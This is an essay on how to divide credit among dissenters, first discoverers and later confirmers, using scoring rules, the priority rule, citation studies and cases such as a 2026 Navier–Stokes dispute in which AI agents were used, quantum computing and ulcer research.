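Suppose that the third of several ordered outcomes is the true one. Someone who was certain of the fourth missed by one place, and someone who was certain of the first missed by two. The Brier score adds up the squared gaps between the probability given to each outcome and whether it happened (1 or 0), so both people get 2. Their log scores are both infinite.

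The ranked probability score, which meteorologists developed for forecasts of this kind, treats them differently. It compares running totals rather than individual outcomes: the probability of outcome 1, then of outcomes 1 and 2 together, then of 1, 2 and 3. If the third outcome is true, the correct running totals are 0, 0 and 1. The score is the sum of the squared differences between the forecaster's totals and the correct ones. In the table, Gus and Hana both give P = NP a 1% chance.

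| | Running totals | Ranked score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on outcome 4 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| All on outcome 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Williams | 0.25, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.12 |
| Gus | 0.80, 0.95, 0.99 | 1.54 | 1.58 |
| Hana | 0.20, 0.95, 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.52 |

Hana now scores much better than Gus. The running totals here are the probabilities each person gave to SETH, ETH and P ≠ NP, so the ranked score is the sum of three ordinary Brier scores. Hana therefore keeps full credit for doubting SETH. Reporting your true probabilities still gives the best expected score, because it does so for each of the three Brier scores.

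Williams gave P ≠ NP only 80%, so of the 30% he put on ETH being false, 20 points were for P = NP and only 10 were for the third outcome on the ladder, which is what has probably happened. He told Peterman that he had originally put P ≠ NP at about 75% and raised it after his college classmate Scott Aaronson objected. If he had stuck to 75%, only 5 points would have been left for the third outcome. His log score on the four outcomes would have been one bit worse, but his ranked score would have changed by only 0.02. Williams warned that his figures were not rigorous, so it is an advantage here that a small revision to one of them changes the ranked score so little.

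However, the scores depend on which rungs are chosen. Brunner and colleagues argue for replacing ETH with an older and weaker claim, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. SH is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3SAT in time 2^(n^c) for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms don't come close to refuting it. If SH gets its own rung between ETH and P ≠ NP, and SH is true, then P = NP is two rungs from the truth instead of one. People who were certain of P = NP would then get the same score as people who were certain of SETH, even though neither the puzzles nor the forecasts had changed.

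### How close was ETH to the truth?

ETH was itself nearly right. Computer scientists used it to show that hundreds of other problems are hard, by proving that a fast algorithm for any of them would yield a fast one for 3SAT. Brunner and colleagues show that many of these results still hold under SH, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. For example, under ETH no algorithm could decide whether three colours are enough to colour an n-point network in time 2 to the power of anything that grows more slowly than n. Under SH, no algorithm can do it in time 2 to the power of n^c, for any fixed c below 1.

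The practical difference is smaller still. Dias and Lima traced the constants through OpenAI's proof and found that, for puzzles with a limited number of rules per switch, it guarantees an improvement over trying every setting only when the number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. Nobody could ever write down a puzzle that large, so a programmer who believed in ETH would have lost nothing by it so far.

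A general measure of this sort of closeness, which philosophers call truthlikeness or verisimilitude, would be useful. Karl Popper gave the first formal definition in the 1960s. He held that all scientific theories are probably false, but he wanted to say that Newton was closer to the truth than Aristotle. On his definition, one theory is closer to the truth than another if it has all of the other's true consequences and no additional false ones, and does better on at least one of these counts.

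Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974 that this definition never ranks one false theory above another. Suppose the better theory implies some truth that the worse one doesn't. Because the better theory is false, it also implies some falsehood. Joining the two with "and" gives a new falsehood that follows from the better theory but not from the worse one. A similar argument applies if the better theory merely avoids one of the other's mistakes. The definition was meant to compare false theories, so most philosophers gave up on it.

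Tichý, and later Graham Oddie, proposed instead counting how many basic facts a claim gets wrong. If the claim leaves some of those facts open, they average the count over all the possibilities it allows. Ilkka Niiniluoto prefers to combine the distance from the truth to the nearest possibility the claim allows with the distances to all the others. On measures of this kind, a detailed falsehood can score better than a vague truth, which is an attractive result. Fay's verdict that the dam is unsafe was true, but it allows so many possible faults, most of them nothing like the real one, that Eli's mistaken claim could reasonably rank above it.

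Miller objected that the number of mistakes in a claim depends on how one breaks it into parts. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. One forecaster said cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake. Another said cold, dry and still, which is three. Now call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. Anyone can describe the same weather by saying whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and the true answer is yes to all three. In these terms, the first forecaster gets all three wrong, and the second gets only the temperature wrong.

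The natural reply is that "Minnesotan" is a silly word and "rainy" isn't. Oddie has looked for principled reasons to treat some properties as more basic than others, while Niiniluoto accepts that the right measure depends on what the inquirer wants to know. Niiniluoto's answer seems more useful for dividing credit, because it isn't always obvious which description is the silly one. For example, if SH is true, ETH is right on one sensible measure of an algorithm's running time and wrong on another. Stearns and Hunt graded problems by the power of the input's length that appears in the exponent, and ETH is exactly right that this power is 1 for 3SAT. Impagliazzo and Paturi asked what fraction of n appears in the exponent, and here ETH is wrong because the fraction shrinks to zero.

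### Grading Dev and Eli

Dev and Eli asserted their views without giving probabilities. If the company treats them as having been certain, their log scores for the true fault are both infinite, which doesn't help much in comparing them. Suppose instead that before drilling it had asked them, and one of the experts who had approved the plan, for three probabilities: that the dam was unsafe, that clay was the reason if it was unsafe, and that the clay lay under the wall if clay was the reason. The numbers are invented, but they fit what each person said.

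| | Unsafe | Clay, if unsafe | Under the wall, if clay | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli | 90% | 80% | 25% | 0.15 + 0.32 + 2.00 = 2.47 |
| Dev | 90% | 5% | 50% | 0.15 + 4.32 + 1.00 = 5.47 |
| Approving expert | 10% | 50% | 50% | 3.32 + 1.00 + 1.00 = 5.32 |

Eli does far better than Dev. Dev does slightly worse than even an expert who thought the dam was safe, because he lost more credit for his confidence in the wrong reason than he gained for his correct verdict.

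Whether that is fair depends on what the company needed to know. If it only had to decide whether to stop building, it should use the first column alone, where Dev and Eli are equal and the approving expert is far behind. In that case Dev's objection was valuable, even though he was lucky. If the company had to find the fault and fix it, all three columns matter and Dev should get almost nothing.

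Eli's remaining penalty is nearly all for location, and the company may want to give him credit for being close. It could divide the site into sections along the valley, ask for a probability for each, and use the ranked score. He would lose little if the spillway is next to the wall, where a crew that knew to look for clay would probably have tried next. He should lose more if it is on the far side of the valley, because the crew might have drilled where he said, found nothing and gone home.

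## How much more should the first dissenter get than later ones?

Ana and Ben both said that clay lay under the wall, so they score the same on any measure of accuracy. The only difference is that Ana said it a year earlier. Under the priority rule, she would get nearly all the credit and Ben would get little or none.

The American sociologist Robert Merton tried in 1957 to explain why scientists care so much about coming first. *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (Rubin and Schneider, 2021) says he was puzzled that otherwise dignified and reserved people fought hard to stop anyone else from getting the credit. Merton's answer was that scientists think of a discovery as property, though once they publish it anyone can use it, and they keep only others' recognition that it was theirs. A rival who claims the same discovery therefore looks like a thief, even if he found it honestly.

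Rival scientists often make the same discovery independently. Merton drew on 264 such cases in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961). He added in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) that the rediscovery sometimes comes years later, and that few scientists stay calm when they learn that somebody else made the discovery first. He thought a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are working on the problem. He listed more than a dozen people who had already reached this idea independently, including Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

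If discoveries are nearly inevitable, the first discoverer mostly saves everyone else some time. If Ana had kept quiet, the company would have heard about the clay from Ben a year later. That year matters a lot if builders are about to pour concrete, but perhaps not so much that Ben should get no credit.

### The case for paying only the first

In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, the philosopher Michael Strevens (2003) asks which rewards would spread researchers over competing projects so that society benefits most. He defends the priority rule as a way of sending them to the right projects. As he describes it, the rule rewards scientists for what they achieve, not for effort or talent, and counts only the first discovery as an achievement. He compares it with rewarding effort or talent, and with rewarding every success whether or not it came first.

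The rule can look harsh, since a brilliant researcher may work for ten years and get nothing because somebody else finished a week earlier. Strevens's defence depends on the premise that, in much of science, once one team has succeeded, later successes at the same thing bring society little more. So a planner shouldn't reward them as much as the first.

Suppose ten researchers are looking for the cause of a disease. There is an 80% chance that it is a virus and a 20% chance that it is a bacterium. Anyone who looks for the right kind of cause has a 50% chance of finding it, whatever the others do. Each researcher chooses the search they expect to earn the most from.

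- If the planner pays for effort, they earn the same wherever they look, so the money gives them no reason to spread out.
- If everyone who finds the cause gets a full prize, looking for a virus offers a 40% chance of a prize and looking for a bacterium offers 10%. All ten look for a virus, and the chance that anyone finds the cause is about 80%.
- If only the first finder gets a prize, a tenth researcher on the virus would have about an 8% chance of winning it. Alone on the bacterium, she would have 10%. So one person looks for a bacterium, and the chance that anyone finds the cause rises to about 90%.

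The best arrangement would put six on the virus and four on the bacterium, which gives 97.5%. The priority rule falls short of that but does better than rewarding every success. It also gives somebody a reason to pursue an idea that most of her colleagues think is wrong, which is attractive in a rule for rewarding dissent.

However, the researchers in this example spread out because the total prize is fixed, not because the first finder gets all of it. If everyone who found the cause shared the prize equally, each researcher would expect to earn the same as under the priority rule and would make the same choice. Giving the first finder a larger share therefore needs another justification, such as getting results sooner.

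### What the runner-up actually gets

Scientists don't follow the priority rule very strictly. The best evidence comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Journals require them to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The data then stay hidden for some months, usually until the paper appears.

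Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find races. If two teams both uploaded the same structure before either team's data became public, each had finished the work without seeing the other's. The team whose data came out first won. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. Winning was hard to predict from a team's experience or prestige, though it was not perfectly random, so differences between winners and losers mostly reflect the result of the race.

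The losing papers received 21% fewer citations, a split of about 56 to 44 between winner and loser. Losers were also nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the ten leading journals, which accounts for most of the gap. Among papers in the same journal, the difference was only 4%. So the editors and reviewers of the leading journals seem to care much more about priority than do the scientists who later cite the work.

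The effect on careers was larger than one might expect from these figures. Scientists who lost a race received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices who lost received 34% fewer.

The winner's share also depended on the labs' reputations. A high-reputation lab that beat a low-reputation one received 65% of the pair's citations, while a low-reputation lab that beat a high-reputation one received only 46%.

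Scientists overestimate the penalty for publishing second. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected the loser of a race to get 59% fewer citations than the winner, a split of roughly 71 to 29. Because these scientists were responding to a bigger premium than the real one, it is hard to say how large a premium for coming first is needed to keep people working quickly. The premium may already be too big, since Hill and Stein found in a companion paper that competition to publish first leads researchers to rush and lowers the quality of their work.

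In these races, nobody doubted that the proteins had shapes, and the losing team usually finished within months of the winner. A dissenter, by contrast, may have to wait decades for a second person to agree.

### Being first and being heard first

Even people who sincerely follow the priority rule may credit the wrong person, because they can only credit someone they have heard of. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what seemed to be a proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics. The philosopher Grete Hermann found a flaw in the argument in 1935, but hardly anyone noticed. The physicist John Bell found the flaw independently in 1964 and got the credit. Rubin and Schneider point out that Bell had an advantage because physicists by then had a working theory of the kind von Neumann had supposedly ruled out, while Hermann could only say that such a theory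 remained possible.

Later physicists vindicated Hermann's dissent, and under the priority rule she should have received more credit than later dissenters. But as Rubin and Schneider argue, no central body hands out prestige. Each scientist associates a discovery with a name, and the prestige goes to whoever most of them happen to name.

They built a simple computer model of this process with 100 scientists, where each newcomer forms links mainly with people who already have many links. Two scientists make the same discovery at the same time. The program then picks other scientists one by one, and each credits the discoverer named by the nearest person in the network who already has a view. If two thirds of the scientists credit the same discoverer, that person wins the prestige. Otherwise, the two discoverers tie.

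The older scientists tend to win because they have more links and news of their work travels faster. Rubin and Schneider then added a social group whose members had mostly joined the field later. In contests between the groups, the established group won about 42% of the time, lost about 17%, and tied the rest. The two groups were equally skilled and nobody in the model was prejudiced, so the advantage came only from the network. The Matthew effect, the tendency of famous people to get more credit for the same work, could add to it.

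This is a serious problem for Strevens, who calls it plainly fair to reward scientists in proportion to what they contribute. It also affects his argument about choosing projects, since researchers who expect others to overlook them have less reason to pursue an unlikely idea. The model probably exaggerates the problem, because the scientists in it never check a date or change their minds. Real priority disputes sometimes correct the record. But most of the damage comes from informal credit, and an organization like the dam company can avoid it by keeping dated records instead of relying on which engineer's name people remember.

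### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Dated records don't always settle who deserves credit. In September 2026 two teams using AI announced results on a famous mathematical problem within about twelve hours of each other, and they still disagree about what one owed to the other. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that most specialists by then expected the answer the teams found. This is therefore a priority dispute rather than a case of vindicated dissent.

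The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call a blowup. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for an answer. Its official problem statement allows a solver to apply a smooth outside force to the fluid. The Euler equations are a simpler version for fluids without friction.

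Both teams relied on the work of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the pair had shown by 2023 that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a force that isn't smooth. They combined an infinite series of well-behaved flows, while most others in the field were using computer simulations. Their method made them outsiders, but by then others in the field expected the same answer.

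Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge spent about a year extending this method with help from several AI models. Alpöge works at the AI company Anthropic but took part in a personal capacity. On August 15 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. They had planned to spend longer making the proof readable, but OpenAI heard about their progress, and they published on the night of September 7.

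OpenAI describes its effort in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On September 1 its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the Clay Institute's problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 100 AI agents first found a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI then moved its resources to Navier–Stokes, where about 10,000 agents found a blowup with a smooth force about 88 hours after the effort began. The company announced this on September 8, with a computer-checked version of the proof.

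OpenAI recognizes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were first to solve the Euler problem with a smooth force, and claims the Navier–Stokes result for itself. Buckmaster's complaint is about how OpenAI reached that result. He had put drafts of his work into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and says he got no answer when he asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions. He was also suspicious because almost nobody else was using a smooth force. In his original statement, quoted in Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*, he said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and was not accusing anyone. He later told NPR, for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), that there was "so much circumstantial evidence" that OpenAI knew more than it had admitted.

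OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before they published it, and says that the proofs differ significantly. It says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but calls this unlikely. Buckmaster says that Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge left off a joint paper because Alpöge works for a rival. Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory".

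On November 20, as Tao reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge and Buckmaster proved that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This is stronger than OpenAI's September result, because zero force is a special case of a smooth force. The same day, they and Matei Coiculescu published a readable proof for the Euler equations with no force.

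| Result | Who announced it |
|---|---|
| A version of Euler blows up under a rough force | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, by 2023 |
| Euler blows up under a smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, September 7, 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes blows up under a smooth force | OpenAI, September 8, 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes blows up with no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster, November 20, 2026 |

Listing the results separately settles much of the dispute, as it did for oxygen and the expanding universe. It credits each team for something it did, including Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whom a single prize for the last step would leave out. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called those two the heroes of the story.

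The table can't show how independent OpenAI's result was. Even if no details leaked, the rumour was useful because it suggested that at least one of these problems could now be solved and was worth spending several million dollars of computing on. OpenAI had more information than someone who had heard nothing, but less than someone who had read a rival's proof.

Strevens's premise fits this case fairly well. Once a computer has checked one proof, a second proof of the same result hardly makes anyone surer that it is true, but it may help people understand why. NPR found that mathematicians believed OpenAI's 166-page proof but had learned very little from it. A later proof that people can read could be worth more to them than the first.

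The dispute also shows that a large reward for coming first can encourage haste and secrecy. Buckmaster apologized for the quality of the papers he and Alpöge had rushed out. Globes' *אחרי סערת OpenAI* reports that in November they again published before final editing because they feared others would beat them. Live Science quotes Tao's warning that a mere rumour can now set off an enormous AI effort, and that mathematicians may stop sharing promising ideas. A dissenter who keeps quiet until her case is complete may protect her priority, but nobody can act on her warning in the meantime.

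### When a second dissenter adds something

The dam company had no way to check Ana's memo at her desk, so it had to decide whether to believe her. Strevens's premise fails here because, while people still doubt a claim, a second person who reaches it independently gives them another reason to believe it.

Suppose that before any objections the company put the chance of clay under the wall at 5%, and that a memo like Ana's is three times as likely to arrive if the clay is there as if it isn't. The memo then has a likelihood ratio of 3. The company turns its 5% into odds of 1 to 19 and multiplies by 3, which gives 3 to 19, or about 14%. If Ben's report has the same likelihood ratio and is independent of Ana's memo, the company multiplies by 3 again and gets 9 to 19, or about 32%.

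| What the company has | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance of clay |
|---|---|---|
| No objections | 1 | 5% |
| Ana's memo | 3 | 14% |
| Ana's memo and a copy of it | 3 | 14% |
| Ana's memo and Ben's independent report | 9 | 32% |
| The same, but both used one old map | 4.5 | 19% |
| Two independent objections, but eight other reviewers found nothing | 1.2 | 6% |

A copied report adds no evidence if the copier checked nothing, because the copier would have written it whether or not the clay was there. Ben's report more than doubles the probability. It adds more percentage points than Ana's did, but only because hers had already raised the starting probability. If Ben had written first, the numbers would be the same with the names reversed.

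Whether this matters depends on how much evidence the company needs before it should act. If drilling costs a fifth as much as mistakenly building on clay, the company should drill once the chance of clay passes 20%. Neither Ana's memo nor Ben's report would justify drilling on its own, but together they would. If drilling were cheap enough that a 10% chance justified it, the company should have drilled as soon as it read Ana's memo, and Ben's report would matter only because the company hadn't.

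Everything Ben told the company was already in its files, but the files alone were not enough reason to believe the claim. A second report is less useful to software companies, because their engineers can usually reproduce a flaw from the first.

Independence has to be judged more carefully here than in a priority dispute. When Merton called discoveries independent, he meant that the scientists had not learned from each other. He also thought they were responding to the same ideas and pressures, and people who respond to the same things can make the same mistakes. If Ana and Ben both relied on an old map of the valley, an error in it would have misled them both. In the table, their shared reliance on the map halves the likelihood ratio of Ben's report, and the chance of clay rises only to just under 20%. If the map were their only evidence, Ben's report would add nothing, even though he had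 never seen Ana's memo.

The company should also count the people who looked and did not object. In the last row, each of ten reviewers is assumed to have a 30% chance of objecting if there is clay and a 10% chance if there isn't. Each objection then has a likelihood ratio of 3, and each silence has a ratio of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, so eight silences almost cancel the two objections. This doesn't apply to reviewers who never looked, or who noticed the clay and were afraid to mention it. Silence is weaker evidence that there is no clay when objecting is risky.

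A fixed prize made sense when a second success was worth little. But Ben's report was worth something, and if Ana had to share a fixed prize with him, she would have a reason to hope that nobody checked her claim. The company should therefore pay Ben from a separate sum, as long as he can show that he didn't get the idea from her memo and that he came forward before the drilling settled the question.

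Ana should still get more than Ben. She gave the company an extra year to act, and she spoke up when nobody else had. But if neither warning was enough by itself, a split like the protein teams' 56 to 44 seems closer to what Ana and Ben contributed than giving her all the credit.

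## What do those who spread or prove a view deserve?

Everything Chloe told the company was already in Ana's memo, but the company drilled because of her. The economist Robin Hanson argued on his blog that people who take up an unpopular idea late, after somebody else has suffered for defending it, tend to get too much of the credit. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied on his own blog that such people often turn a promising idea into something that works. His main example was quantum computing.

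### Why it can pay to be late

In *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*, Hanson imagines two researchers early in their careers, one with the standard view of a subject and the other with an unpopular one. The people who hand out jobs and money slightly favour the first, which over the years brings him better posts, publications and contacts. The contrarian falls behind unless she is unusually able or keeps her odd views as a sideline.

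Suppose the unpopular view becomes respectable after one to three decades. The cautious researcher then moves into the area, along with ambitious funders who want the prestige of backing it first. The contrarian got there earlier and knows the ideas better, but he can explain them in terms that mainstream researchers understand, and his reputation helps the funders establish the area. If he wins the first few contests for money and jobs, journals, students and reporters start to prefer him too. His methods probably differ from hers, and they come to seem the important ones. People then see him as the real innovator and assume she got lucky.

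Hanson advises people who want credit to build a conventional career and quietly ignore unpopular ideas, since an old quotation attacking one could embarrass them later. When an idea is ripe, they should take it, rename it, change the methods and dismiss its originators as weirdos. He advises people who want influence to take up the idea early, because influence is easier to get than it seems. They shouldn't be too discouraged if few colleagues agree, since most people prefer credit and so have a reason to avoid the idea even if it is sound.

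This is plausible, and fame distorts credit in other ways too. But Hanson's evidence is a list of eight people, including himself, whom he chose because they fit his claim. A reader of Aaronson's blog replied that three of them were overhyped. Hanson also says that celebrated contrarians are usually not real contrarians, because they needed powerful allies to win, so it is hard to think of a case that would count against him.

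### Quantum computing

A quantum computer uses the odd behaviour of very small particles to do some calculations much faster than an ordinary computer. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch, who is on Hanson's list, described such a machine in the abstract and asked whether it might help with ordinary problems. Aaronson, in *On Deutsches, Shors, and Vaziranis*, calls him a true pioneer but is rude about his one concrete algorithm. The algorithm checked whether two bits differ with one lookup instead of two, and it worked only half the time. Later researchers made it reliable, but comparing two bits twice as fast is not enough reason to build a new kind of computer.

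More conventional researchers then took over. Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani found the first problem on which the quantum advantage grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Daniel Simon set out to show that the advantage was an illusion, and instead found a problem on which it is exponential. Peter Shor adapted Simon's method to factor large numbers, which would break the widely used RSA encryption. The physicist John Preskill recalls in *Quantum computing 40 years later* (2021) that interest in the field soared only after Shor's result.

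Aaronson thinks that Deutsch and Shor both deserve their fame, but that popular accounts shortchange the people in between, such as Bernstein, Vazirani and Simon. Shor's *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022) gives good evidence for this. Shor became interested in quantum computing when he heard Vazirani speak at Bell Labs in 1992, but he got nowhere until he read Simon's paper. He saw it only because he sat on the committee choosing papers for a leading conference, which rejected it although he argued for it. Simon's algorithm finds how often a function repeats itself, and Shor knew that the discrete logarithm, which like factoring is used to protect encrypted messages, also involves repetition. He solved the discrete logarithm problem in April 1994 and factoring later the same week. In *Introduction to Quantum Algorithms* he again singles out Simon's work for leading him to the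 factoring algorithm.

Other people spread the result. Vazirani presented it at a meeting in Santa Fe that Shor couldn't attend, and Artur Ekert and Richard Jozsa wrote a paper explaining it to physicists. When Aaronson published his defence of the people in between, Shor commented that it left out Jozsa and Gilles Brassard.

Shor had shown what a quantum computer could do, but many physicists doubted that anyone could build one. Factoring a large number might take a billion steps, and each step seemed to need an accuracy of one part in a billion. Shor then found a way to correct the errors, and Andrew Steane independently found a closely related method around the same time. Part of Shor's first scheme had an earlier, unnoticed originator in Asher Peres, who had published it in 1985 for a different purpose. Shor learned of this only afterwards.

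Aaronson has less sympathy for people who contribute nothing but claims. He compares them to companies that patent every obvious idea they can think of, do nothing with the patents, and sue whoever builds a successful business on one. Their scientific equivalents publish one flaky idea after another without data or calculations, then complain of theft if somebody spends years showing that one of these ideas was right, or even 10% right. Deutsch was nothing like this, as Aaronson says, because he defined his machine precisely and proved things about it.

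Hanson answered in the comments that the important question is whether each side's relative credit matches the value it provides and the risks it takes. He said he had never claimed that contrarians get no credit, or that conservatives should get none.

An invented example shows why the risk matters. Suppose an unpopular idea has a 10% chance of proving right, and a researcher who works on it early loses 5 points of standing whether or not it does. If the idea proves right, its supporters have 100 points of credit to divide. She needs more than 50 of them to make the early work worthwhile, because a 10% chance of 50 points is worth 5 points on average. Someone who waits for the answer risks almost nothing and will join for a much smaller share. But a generous share for early supporters also encourages people to back bad ideas. If early supporters got all 100 points, backing any idea with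 more than a 5% chance of proving right would be worthwhile.

Greg Kuperberg, a mathematician, objected in the same comments that the standard path is risky too. Universities, he wrote, are full of people who do respectable, difficult work and never get a permanent job because somebody else did it slightly better. If so, a dissenter gives up less than Hanson supposes and needs less compensation.

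Quantum computing doesn't fit Hanson's story very well, because the area wasn't yet safe when Shor moved into it. A leading conference had just rejected Simon's paper, and Shor told nobody about his own project because he thought it was a long shot. The field became respectable largely because of him. But Hanson has a point about where the idea came from. Aaronson himself later asked, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, why academic computer scientists hadn't invented quantum computing.

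### Does an unheard view deserve credit?

In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed, half jokingly, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He called this Stigler's law of eponymy and credited it to Robert Merton, so that the law would be an example of itself. Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in lists of numbers, is another example. Frank Benford stated it in 1938, but Simon Newcomb had published it in 1881.

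His father, the economist George Stigler, gave a reason not to mind this very much. He remarked that if scientists ignore an early and valid statement of a theory but accept a later one, this proves that a science takes up ideas only when they fit its current state. If so, the first statement changed nothing, and the person who made the successful one seems to deserve the credit.

That is a good argument about influence, but using it to divide credit would let an audience cancel a dissenter's credit by refusing to listen. A reward meant to get people to speak up should depend mostly on what they control. They can state the claim clearly, give their evidence and send it to someone who could act on it, but they have much less control over whether that person reads it.

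Some dissenters don't need an audience because they can bet on their views. Michael Burry bet against American mortgages before the crash of 2008. One of Hanson's readers points out that other investors copied Burry's methods, but that his trades left a record and made him a great deal of money. Most dissenters can't do this, so they depend on somebody to keep track of their contributions. In *Intellectual Status Isn’t That Different*, Hanson argues that insiders' histories of their own fields are especially unreliable about who was first. He suggests it could be worth spending half of all research budgets on historians to record who contributed what. That seems far too much, since dated records cost so little.

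### Papers that nobody cited for decades

In 2004 the Dutch information scientist Anthony van Raan coined the term "sleeping beauty" for a paper that hardly anyone cites for years and then suddenly becomes popular. The paper that draws attention to it is its "prince".

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured this in 22 million papers. They gave each one a "beauty coefficient":

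B = the sum, from t = 0 to the peak year, of (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations the paper received t years after publication. The line ℓₜ shows how many it would have received that year if its citations had risen steadily from the start to the peak. A paper that gets no citations until it peaks at 20 in year 10 scores 90. If the same peak comes in year 20 instead, the paper scores 190. If its citations rise by 2 a year until they reach 20, it scores 0.

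| Paper | Published | Took off | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to points | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on whether quantum mechanics is complete | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

Chance doesn't explain such scores. When Ke and colleagues shuffled the citations among physics papers at random, keeping the dates in order, no paper scored above 30, while one paper from 1951 scored 1,722 in the real data. They also found no clear line between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so delayed recognition is a matter of degree.

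If popularizers were easy to replace, one might expect someone to have rescued these papers sooner. Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, reports that for papers in a deep sleep, the chance of waking falls steeply as the sleep gets longer. So a paper the first few readers pass over may well stay forgotten. The lists can't include good papers that nobody rescued, so they probably understate the problem.

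But many of these papers could not have gained much from a champion until a use for them appeared. About 80% of the thousand highest scorers got at least three quarters of their citations from other fields. Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of a conflict within a small group went almost unnoticed for some thirty years. It became famous as a side effect when two researchers used its data to test their method for finding communities in networks.

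Sleeping beauties are also weak evidence about dissent. Nobody had rejected Hummers and Offeman's recipe for graphite oxide. Einstein and his co-authors did dissent, and their paper became popular, but most physicists still don't accept its conclusion that quantum mechanics is incomplete.

Citations also don't clearly identify the prince. Miura and Sakata (2022), in *Storyteller*, look at papers published before the sleeping beauty took off and choose the one most often cited with it. For a 1974 paper by Osamu Shimomura and others on a glowing jellyfish protein, the prince was another of Shimomura's papers, from 1979. That result leaves out Martin Chalfie and Roger Tsien, who turned the protein into a tool for biologists and shared a Nobel Prize with Shimomura. If the prince can be any paper published within five years of the takeoff, it is a 1996 paper by a different group.

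Miura and Sakata also looked for intermediaries. Of the papers that cite a sleeping beauty after its prince appears but before it takes off, about a quarter also cite the prince. Later researchers who used one of these linking papers were somewhat more likely to cite the sleeping beauty too, but the linking papers were too few to explain the sudden rise in citations.

The study of sleeping beauties has a forgotten originator of its own. Eugene Garfield, who founded the first large citation index for science, wrote about "delayed recognition" in 1980. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) reports that other researchers cited his paper only 10 times up to 2004. Van Raan's article that year gave the subject a new name and a new way to measure it, but didn't cite Garfield's paper. Garfield's paper then got 20 citations between 2007 and 2010.

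This resembles Hanson's recipe for taking credit, except that Garfield was already eminent in the field and van Raan called Garfield's work pioneering in a 2015 paper. By 2004 Garfield had co-written an article calling delayed recognition a myth, so van Raan deserves a good deal of credit for reviving a subject that its originator had come to doubt.

### What proof added in the case of ulcers

In 1966 John Lykoudis, the Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics, published a booklet at his own expense that plainly argued that an infectious agent causes ulcers. But he had not found the agent, and his evidence was that his patients got better.

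That left room for doubt. As David Gorski explains in Science-Based Medicine, doctors at the time often diagnosed ulcers from symptoms and judged a treatment by whether the patient felt relief. Even a clear response to antibiotics would not have proved an infection, because these drugs can have other effects. Erythromycin, for example, speeds up movement in the gut.

Robin Warren and Barry Marshall supplied much of what was missing. According to Berche, Warren used silver stains, which make the bacteria easier to see, and collected about 135 stomach samples over three years. Marshall then took samples from about a hundred people and found the bacteria in 80 to 100% of those with ulcers. The two also grew the bacteria in the laboratory, so others could check their work. An Australian meeting of stomach specialists rejected their first summary in 1982, but experts on a similar group of bacteria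 listened to them, and some repeated the findings. Another team ran the controlled trial that settled the matter in 1993.

Warren and Marshall had better tools than Lykoudis. Warren (2005) notes in his Nobel lecture, *Helicobacter*, that well-preserved samples of stomach lining were rare before 1970. He also says that people have asked whether he stole the discovery, and he firmly denies that he did.

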